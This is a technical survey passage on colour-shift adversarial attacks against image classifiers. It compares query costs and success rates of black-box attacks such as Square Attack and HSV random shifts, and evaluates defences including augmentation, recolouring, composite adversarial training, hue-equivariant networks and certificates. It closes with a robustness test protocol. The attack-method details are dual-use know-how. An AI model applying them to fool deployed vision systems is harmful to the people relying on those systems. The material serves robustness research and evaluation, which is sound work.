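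Colour-shift attacks can also have a negligible effect when transferred to another model. Xue and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that answers questions about pictures, whether each picture belonged to its correct class. It wrongly rejected 6.9% of the unaltered pictures, 6.4% to 6.5% of those altered by ColorFool, and 7.7% to 8.3% of those altered by the HSV random-shift attack.

### What norm-bounded attacks cost in queries

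Square Attack needs the model's probabilities or logits. It first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raised or lowered to the L∞ limit. It then repeatedly picks a random square, sets its colour channels to the upper or lower limit, and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to a mistake. When Roith and colleagues reran it on three ImageNet networks, it failed on at most 0.3% of pictures and averaged about 197 queries on the first network.

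The more recent Superpixel Attack is slightly stronger than Square Attack for the same number of queries. GreedyPixel, also more recent, uses a substitute model to rank the pixels by importance, then tries all eight ways of moving each pixel's three channels up or down by the maximum allowed. One pass over a 224×224 image would take 401,408 queries, so a budget of 20,000 covers only 5% of the pixels. GreedyPixel works well on CIFAR-10, where Wang and colleagues report 100% success with 1,997 queries on average, but less well on ImageNet.

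| Attack | What it reads | Limit | Target | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Probabilities | 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 100 | 47.6% |
| Square Attack | Probabilities | 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 84.6% |
| Superpixel Attack | Probabilities | 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 87.3% |
| GreedyPixel | Logits | 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 13,152 on average | 60.0% |
| HSV random-shift attack | Label | Full hue circle | ResNet-50 | at most 1,000 | 88.9% |
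| Particle swarm | Probabilities | 20 decibels | ResNet-34 | 4,000 | 96.5% |

All the targets in this table are ordinary ImageNet networks, but the success rates have different denominators. Oe and colleagues, who supply the first three rows, count every image the model misclassifies after the attack, including those it misclassified beforehand, so their results for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 need particular care. Square Attack's success rate on that model rises from 40.4% after 100 queries to 46.7% after 1,000, a gain of only 6 percentage points, compared with 37 for the ordinary network.

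Colour shifts seem to need fewer queries than norm-bounded attacks when the model returns only a label, but they have no obvious advantage when it returns probabilities. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) puts strong score-based attacks at dozens of queries and label-only attacks at thousands, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also describes label-only attacks as often less efficient. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* reports its label-only results at 5,000 queries, while the HSV random-shift attack stops at 1,000 and often succeeds much sooner. However, label-only attacks usually use most of their queries to shrink a change that already works, which the HSV attack doesn't attempt.

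The newest unrestricted attacks use these search methods too. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) includes a version of Square Attack that searches the internal representation of an image generator. The norm limit of 0.1 applies to that representation, so the pixels can change much more.

### Three results on adversarially trained models

Adversarially trained networks have produced very different results under colour shifts. A CIFAR-10 network kept only 8.4% accuracy under the HSV random-shift attack, while an ImageNet network kept 38.1% under Hsiung and colleagues' hue search. In *SCOOTER*, the HSV attack succeeded on only 14.2% of ImageNet images.

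The three results can be compared by the share of correctly classified pictures on which each attack fooled the network. For the CIFAR-10 result, that share is at least 90.4%. The hue search left an accuracy of 38.1%, but some of the errors are not due to the attack, because adversarially trained ImageNet networks also misclassify many ordinary pictures. If such a network starts at 60% accuracy, for example, the search has fooled it on (60 − 38.1) / 60 = 36.5% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The *SCOOTER* figure of 14% already covers only correctly classified pictures.

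The search range can't explain this order. *SCOOTER* had the lowest success rate, even though it used the same range and the same number of trials, 1,000, as the 2018 experiment, and a wider range than the hue search, which did not vary saturation.

Gradients are an unlikely explanation too. Hsiung and colleagues took ten gradient steps for each picture, while the HSV attack drew a thousand random hues. A thousand random points on the hue circle typically leave no gap wider than about 3 degrees, so the random search should find most of the hues that ten gradient steps would find. It may find more, since gradient steps can get stuck at local optima.

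The data probably explain much of the gap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. ColorFool's experiment with the adversarially trained ResNet-110 supports this, because the HSV attack changed the label on 96.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures there as well. A picture only 32 pixels wide has little fine detail to identify an object once its colour is misleading. But size alone doesn't predict the result. SVHN pictures are just as small, and the hue search hardly affected them, presumably because a digit's colour gives no information about which digit it is.

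The best candidate explanation for the gap between the two ImageNet results is that *SCOOTER* selected pictures that its network classified with high confidence. The networks also differed, so this needs a test, such as running the HSV attack on *SCOOTER*'s network with a random sample of correctly classified pictures. If the success rate rose from 14% to around a third, selection would account for most of the difference.

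Until then, 14.2% is a poor estimate of how well adversarial training protects against colour shifts. Natural Color Fool succeeded on 92.2% of the same pictures with the same network, so even these confident answers were vulnerable to other colour changes.

### What each test shows about a model

| Test | What a high success rate shows | What a low success rate leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded attack with gradients | Small, carefully chosen noise changes the label | Larger, smoother changes may still work |
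| Norm-bounded attack with queries | An outsider can find such noise without the weights | More queries or a better search may succeed |
| One random colour shift per picture | The model makes mistakes under colour changes that nobody chose to fool it | An attacker who tries many shifts may succeed |
| Search over one hue and one saturation shift | The label depends on overall colour, if people still name the object correctly | Recolouring regions separately may work |
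| Region-by-region recolouring | Colour somewhere in the picture affects the label, possibly only in the background | Other regions, colours or larger budgets may work |
| Transfer of colour-shifted pictures | The models share a weakness, if matched shifts beat shuffled ones | A direct attack on the model may work |
| Colour attack followed by a filter | The mistake survives that filter | An attacker who includes the filter in the search may do better |

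## Making a classifier resist colour shifts, and testing that it does

Adversarial training on small pixel changes gives little protection against colour shifts, so a classifier that must withstand them needs a defence aimed at colour. The simplest defence adds a few lines to the training code, while others require redesigning the network or retraining the model for days on dozens of processors. Most of these defences lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, because colour often helps distinguish classes.

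### Training on colour-shifted pictures

Colour augmentation adds recoloured copies of the training pictures, with their original labels, so that the network learns to recognise a frog whatever its colour. Hosseini and Poovendran trained a VGG16 on both the original CIFAR-10 pictures and randomly shifted ones. Its accuracy under the HSV random-shift attack was 69.1%, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary VGG16. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was lower than the ordinary network's, at 89.9% compared with 93.6%.

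Whether this is a good trade depends on how many pictures an attacker will alter. If a defence lowers accuracy by c points on ordinary pictures and raises it by g points on attacked ones, it reduces the total number of mistakes once the share of attacked pictures exceeds

c / (c + g).

For the augmented VGG16, c is 3.7 and g is 63.4, so the break-even point is 5.5%. This treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If one successful attack does more harm than many ordinary errors, the break-even point is lower.

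The 69.1% figure probably overstates how well the defence works, because the training shifts came from the same range as the attack's (any hue, and up to ±1 of added saturation). Hosseini and Poovendran warn that the network is likely to remain vulnerable to other changes that preserve the object. An experiment by Zimmerli and colleagues supports this. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet pictures, half of them overlaid with translucent geometric patterns. The networks then performed well on patterns of other shapes, densities and opacities, but less well on patterns in new colours.

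To test whether a network has learned to rely less on colour in general, a developer can leave part of the range of colour shifts out of training. For example, the training shifts could cover only 270 degrees of the hue circle, and the developer could compare accuracy inside and outside the missing quarter. A large gap would mean that the network has learned particular colours instead.

Jiang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from augmentation. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the success rate of their particle-swarm attack from 97.6% to 90.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.1% to 88.6%. StyleMix, a training method that mixes the content and style of different pictures, lowered the success rate almost as much, to 91.2%, with no loss of clean accuracy.

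The two results are hard to reconcile, because the swarm must stay within fairly tight limits while the 2018 attack can turn a frog violet. One possible reason is that the swarm's RGB shifts tint greys and change brightness, and training on hue shifts may not prepare a network for that. The amount of augmentation may also differ, but Jiang and colleagues say only that they added some colour-shifted pictures to the training set.

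### Changing the picture before classification

A defender can also process each picture before the classifier sees it. Jiang and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, with these results for the swarm on CIFAR-10:

| Processing | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 97.6% |
| Colour depth of 4 bits per channel | 88.5% | 96.0% |
| Colour depth of 2 bits per channel | 50.0% | 93.1% |
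| Random colour shift, up to ±0.1 | 86.6% | 85.5% |
| Random colour shift, up to ±0.2 | 69.1% | 76.6% |
| Greyscale, then recolouring | 88.3% | 8.2% |

**Lower colour depth** rounds each channel to fewer levels. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, about 0.067 apart, so a shift of 0.1 still moves every value by one or two levels. With 2 bits the levels are 0.33 apart, and the same shift moves only about 30% of values, which still preserves the tint on average. Rounding to 2 bits also destroys most of the detail that the classifier needs.

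**A random colour shift** is meant to disrupt a tint that the attacker has tuned precisely. At ±0.2, it lowers both the attack's success rate and the clean accuracy by 21 percentage points, which is a poor trade-off.

**Greyscale and recolouring** removes all colour, then adds plausible colours back with DDColor, a network that colours greyscale pictures. The last row of the table gives results for a DDColor trained on the original CIFAR-10 pictures. With a DDColor trained on other data, such as ImageNet, the attack's success rate was still only 10.7%, but clean accuracy fell to 79.7%. The classifier was also trained with colour augmentation, but augmentation alone left the success rate at 90.8%, so the processing step seems to account for most of the improvement.

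The account of this experiment does not say whether the swarm queried the whole system or only the classifier behind the recolouring step. In the second case, 8.2% would measure how well old attack pictures survive a new defence, which says little about an attacker who adapts. There is some reason to think the defence would hold up anyway. The usual greyscale formula turns an RGB shift of (r, g, b) into a single brightness change,

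0.299r + 0.587g + 0.114b,

so the attacker has one number left to search instead of three. Under the 20-decibel limit, that number cannot exceed about 0.12 in either direction.

Other colour attacks are less constrained. ColorFool mostly keeps lightness fixed, so greyscale conversion should undo most of its changes. The HSV random-shift attack can change luminance, so the letters on a sign may vanish in greyscale, and recolouring can't restore them. The effects of GLoFool's contrast and sharpening filters also remain after conversion.

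Recolouring is also a bad choice when the correct label depends on colour, as with the ripeness of tomatoes, because the classifier then relies on the colours DDColor predicts rather than the real ones. For tasks that don't depend on colour, a classifier trained directly on greyscale pictures would be a useful comparison. It discards the same information without the extra network, and if it does equally well, the recolouring step is unnecessary.

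### Searching for the worst shifts during training

Random augmentation mostly shows the network shifts that it already handles. Adversarial training instead looks for the shift that causes the most trouble for each picture. Hsiung and colleagues do this for hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and norm-bounded noise together. Their training solves

minimise over the weights: the average over pictures of (the largest loss over the permitted changes),

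where the loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class.

Finding the largest loss exactly would take too long, so they approximate it for each picture as follows:

1. Put the six kinds of change in some order.
2. Start the first kind at a random setting within its interval.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that setting, and move the setting one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. Repeat for seven steps in training, or ten in testing.
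4. Apply the change, and search the next kind on the picture as altered so far.

This search uses gradients, so a developer can test their own model with it, but someone with only query access can't.

The order of some pairs of changes affects the result. Adding 0.2 of brightness to a value of 0.5 and then multiplying by 1.3 for contrast gives 0.91, while the reverse order gives 0.85. Hsiung and colleagues therefore also use gradients to search for the most damaging order. Hue and saturation are separate components of HSV, so a test restricted to those two can apply them in either order and skip the search.

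The table shows ImageNet results for ResNet-50 networks. "Five changes" combines every change except the noise, in the order the search found most damaging. AutoAttack measures resistance to norm-bounded noise.

| Training | Unaltered | Hue search | Saturation search | Five changes | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 72.5% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Norm-bounded adversarial | 62.4% | 38.1% | 58.4% | 9.0% | 28.9% |
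| Composite | 60.0% | 51.0% | 58.1% | 38.9% | 20.9% |

Composite training roughly halves the success rate of the hue search, which fools the ordinary network on 34.3% of the pictures it had classified correctly and the composite network on 17.7%. But the composite network is 16 points less accurate on unaltered pictures, so under the hue search the two networks label almost the same share of pictures correctly. A developer who worries only about hue would therefore lose accuracy by using composite training, unless about 99% or more of the pictures were attacked.

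Composite training raises accuracy against all five changes together by 18.3 points, and the break-even point is 47%. It makes most sense for someone who expects several kinds of change at once and also wants resistance to noise.

Most of the lost accuracy probably comes from the noise. The norm-bounded network was already 13.7 points less accurate than the ordinary one, and composite training, which starts from a network of that kind, loses only another 2.4 points. Training on hue and saturation without noise might therefore reduce accuracy much less, but Hsiung and colleagues include the noise in all their composite training.

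The training takes a lot of computation. On ImageNet it ran for about three days on 64 graphics processors, or roughly 4,600 processor-hours. To test whether the search helped, Hsiung and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with random changes of the five kinds, together with ordinary norm-bounded adversarial training. This combination raised a norm-bounded network's accuracy under the five changes in random order from 16.6% to 54.6%, while composite training reached 71.6%.

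Random changes supplied about two thirds of the improvement. They might help even more with new random settings at every pass through the data, since this experiment used altered pictures generated once, in advance.

### How thorough is the hue search?

The step size in Hsiung and colleagues' search is 2.5 times the width of the interval, divided by twice the number of steps. For hue in testing, that is

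2.5 × 360° / (2 × 10) = 45°.

A single run therefore moves around the hue circle in steps of an eighth of a turn, except when an end of the interval cuts a step short. The search can easily step over a narrow band of hues that fools the network.

Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the search misses many colour shifts that would fool a classifier. The search fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 14.4% of correctly classified pictures. In Shamsabadi and colleagues' tests, the HSV random-shift attack changed a ResNet-50's label on 86.3% of all pictures. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks came from different training runs and the HSV attack also makes large changes to saturation. Still, Hosseini and Poovendran fooled VGG16 on more than 14% of pictures with a single random hue.

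Composite training lowers the 14.4% to 1.6%, which makes the network look nearly immune. A tester should run a thousand random hue and saturation shifts on the same network before relying on that figure.

The companion paper *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) introduced a public leaderboard based on these attacks. At publication, the third-placed ImageNet entry had 38.1% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 9.8% under the five combined changes. The leader, the paper's own composite network, had 20.9% and 36.2% respectively. A ranking by resistance to noise can therefore be a poor guide to resistance to other changes.

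They also report a rank correlation of only 0.16 between AutoAttack and the five changes across ten models. This is weaker evidence, because with ten models even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant. The leaderboard is also limited for judging colour shifts because it ranks models by their accuracy under all six changes, including rotation and noise, and its leading entry trained on the same intervals that the benchmark uses for testing.

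### Networks that ignore hue rotation

A network can also resist hue shifts by design. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) treats a hue shift as a rotation of RGB space around the line of greys, which runs from black to white. For a rotation by an angle θ, let

c = cos θ, a = (1 − c)/3 and b = sin θ/√3.

The new channels are then

- R′ = (c + a)R + (a − b)G + (a + b)B
- G′ = (a + b)R + (c + a)G + (a − b)B
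- B′ = (a − b)R + (a + b)G + (c + a)B

At 120 degrees, c is −0.5 and both a and b are 0.5, so the formulas move red to green, green to blue and blue to red.

An ordinary convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. A colour-equivariant network applies each filter in n versions, with its weights rotated in hue by successive multiples of 360/n degrees. If the hue of the picture rotates by one of those multiples, the n responses keep their values but swap places. The network can use this to recognise the same pattern in different colours while retaining information about the colour.

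To ignore hue completely, the network must also combine the n responses in a way that does not depend on their order, for example by taking the largest. The network in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) does this in its last layer, and it has fewer filters than the conventional network it is compared with, so that both have a similar number of parameters. The tests use hue-shifted versions of MNIST and of 3D Shapes, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. They do not measure how much accuracy such a network loses on photographs, where colour is more useful.

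The guarantee covers only the n chosen angles, so a network with n = 3 may still fail at 60 degrees. It also covers only rotations in RGB space, which match HSV shifts exactly only at multiples of 120 degrees. For example, rotating the orange-brown pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) by 60 degrees in RGB space gives (0.53, 0.73, 0.13), while the HSV shift gives (0.6, 0.8, 0.2).

Rotating a vivid colour can also push it outside the permitted range. Pure red rotated by 60 degrees becomes (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), which no screen can show, so the software has to move it back into range. The attacker can still change saturation freely.

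For HSV shifts, a developer can get exact protection at chosen angles without a special network. The developer runs the classifier on 12 copies of each picture, with hues 30 degrees apart, and averages the probabilities. Shifting the original by 30 degrees produces the same 12 copies in a different order, so the average stays the same apart from rounding errors. The attacker then has only 30 degrees of hue to search instead of 360. This takes 12 times the computation and probably lowers accuracy, since an ordinary classifier makes more mistakes on the recoloured copies.

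Each of these methods removes information that some classes need. A network that ignores hue completely has little chance of telling lemons from limes, and its average accuracy over a thousand classes could hide the failure.

### Certificates for a range of shifts

A failed attack leaves open whether a better one would succeed, but a certificate rules this out for a stated range of shifts.

Existing verification programs for norm-bounded changes work badly for hue shifts, because the hue interval must first be converted into a norm limit. A limit large enough for even a 10-degree hue shift also allows every pixel to change independently, so the program would have to prove that the classifier resists enormous amounts of noise as well as the tint.

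Mohapatra and colleagues avoid this by adding layers in front of the network that take the size of the shift as input and produce the recoloured picture. The verification program treats the original picture as fixed and the shift as the only unknown. It calculates the correct class's smallest possible lead over the other classes within the interval. If that value is positive, no shift in the interval can change the label. If the program can't prove this for the full hue circle, it can try smaller intervals separately. Certificates for 36 adjoining 10-degree intervals together cover the whole circle.

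*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) certifies accuracy over a whole collection of images instead of the label of each one. Its certified accuracy under hue shifts is the same however large the shifts are. This holds for a classifier that averages its predictions over hue shifts drawn uniformly from the full colour circle, because shifting an image's hue beforehand does not change the distribution of hues in that average.

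For saturation and brightness, the certified accuracy does depend on the size of the change, which the paper measures by a Wasserstein distance. A limit on this distance restricts only the average change across the pictures. A limit of 0.05 allows every picture to change by 0.05, but also allows a tenth of them to change by 0.5 while the rest stay the same. The certificate therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular picture is safe.

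A certificate of either kind covers only the change it describes. A proof that no uniform hue shift changes the label does not rule out an attack that recolours a wall and a lawn separately. A certificate can also hold for a wrong label, so the useful figure is the share of pictures that are both correctly labelled and certified.

### Larger models and better data

Developers often start from a pretrained model, and which one they choose can matter as much as any special defence. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. The last two columns show how often a single random hue shift or saturation change turned a correct answer on ImageNet into a wrong one.

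| Model | Training pictures | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Hue | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 26 million | 80.0% | 14.6% | 2.3% |
| BEiTv2-B | 1.2 million | 86 million | 85.5% | 7.7% | 1.2% |
| BEiTv2-B, more data | 14 million | 86 million | 86.2% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| DINOv2-S | 142 million | 23 million | 80.9% | 7.0% | 1.9% |
| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 1.1 billion | 86.7% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
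| CLIP ViT-L, MetaCLIP data | 2.5 billion | 428 million | 74.2% | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L, DFN data | 2 billion | 428 million | 78.9% | 10.8% | 2.2% |
| SigLIP-B | 22 billion | 203 million | 73.2% | 15.3% | 3.8% |
| PaliGemma | 22 billion | 2.9 billion | 83.7% | 11.5% | 2.5% |

More training data alone does little to help a classifier resist colour shifts. The two BEiTv2 models have the same design, and training one on about ten times as many pictures as the other made no real difference. SigLIP-B was trained on 22 billion pictures and did slightly worse than ResNet-50.

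The quality of the data seems to matter more. The two CLIP models in the table also share a design, and the one trained on the smaller but more strictly filtered dataset made fewer errors under hue shifts. DINOv2-S, trained on a carefully selected dataset, has about the same size and accuracy on clean images as ResNet-50 but half its error rate under hue shifts, though its design and training method differ too.

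Within the DINOv2 family, where all the models use the same data, the error rate falls steadily as model size increases, from 7.0% to 2.1%. PaliGemma is much larger than any DINOv2 model but has a higher error rate than the smallest one, so size helps only when other things are equal.

Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted formulas to their overall results. With data and model size considered together, ten times as many parameters lowered the average success rate by 12.5 percentage points, and ten times as much data lowered it by 0.5 points. These averages cover six categories of change, including geometric patterns, replaced backgrounds, blur and artistic drawings. Hue and saturation make up only half of one category, so the formulas are unsuitable for predicting resistance to colour shifts.

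The researchers tested PaliGemma, a vision-language model, by training a simple classifier on its internal representation of each picture, not by asking it questions about the pictures. The 11.5% therefore applies to that classifier, and a current assistant that reasons about a picture before answering could do better or worse. A small direct test would ask the assistant to choose from a fixed list of classes for 100 pictures at 36 hue angles each, or 3,600 queries.

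### A test protocol

The following test is for a defended classifier that returns probabilities and is claimed to be robust to any hue shift combined with a saturation factor from 0.7 to 1.3.

1. **Choose the pictures.** Take 1,000 random test pictures and run every step on both the defended and the undefended model. Report separately on classes that colour defines.
2. **Search a dense grid.** Try 72 hues, 5 degrees apart, with seven saturation factors, 0.1 apart. Leaving out the original, this takes 503 queries per picture.
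3. **Search around the weakest points.** For pictures that still have the right label, find the five grid points where the correct class has the smallest lead. Around each, try hue changes of up to 4 degrees in steps of 1 and factor changes of up to 0.04 in steps of 0.02, without leaving the stated range. This adds at most 220 queries.
4. **Try unseen colour changes.** Use at least three that the defence did not train on, such as added saturation, a uniform RGB tint and region-by-region recolouring. Give each the same budget on both models.
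5. **Attack the defence itself.** Send every query through the complete system, including any processing step, and adapt the search to the defence.
6. **Check the successes with people.** Remove pictures that viewers no longer name correctly.

Steps 2 and 3 take at most 723,000 queries per model, or about 12 minutes on a computer that classifies a thousand pictures a second. If the model returns only labels, the tester can't measure the correct class's lead, but step 3 can instead search around the settings that fooled the most other pictures.

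The report should give each model's accuracy on the same 1,000 pictures before and after the attack, as well as the success rate, because a defence can halve the success rate without labelling any more attacked pictures correctly, as composite training on ImageNet shows. With 1,000 pictures and a robust accuracy of 70%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 percentage points, so smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

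What step 5 involves depends on the defence:

| Defence | Attack to add |
|---|---|
| Colour augmentation | Shifts just outside the training range |
| Random colour shift | Repeated queries for each candidate, with the answers averaged |
| Greyscale and recolouring | Brightness and contrast changes, and hue shifts that alter luminance |
| Composite training | At least 1,000 random shifts, as well as gradient search |
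| Hue-invariant network | Hues halfway between the protected angles, combined with saturation changes |
| Certificate | A grid inside the certified interval, where any success reveals an error in the proof or the code |

Tests can make a random defence look weaker than it is, as well as stronger. Suppose a defended model gives a wrong answer to 1% of queries, whatever the tint. An attacker who tries 500 shifts on each picture and stops at the first wrong label will appear to succeed on 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3% of pictures, without having found a weakness. The tester should therefore send each shifted picture that got a wrong label another 20 times, and count it as a success only if most of the answers are wrong.
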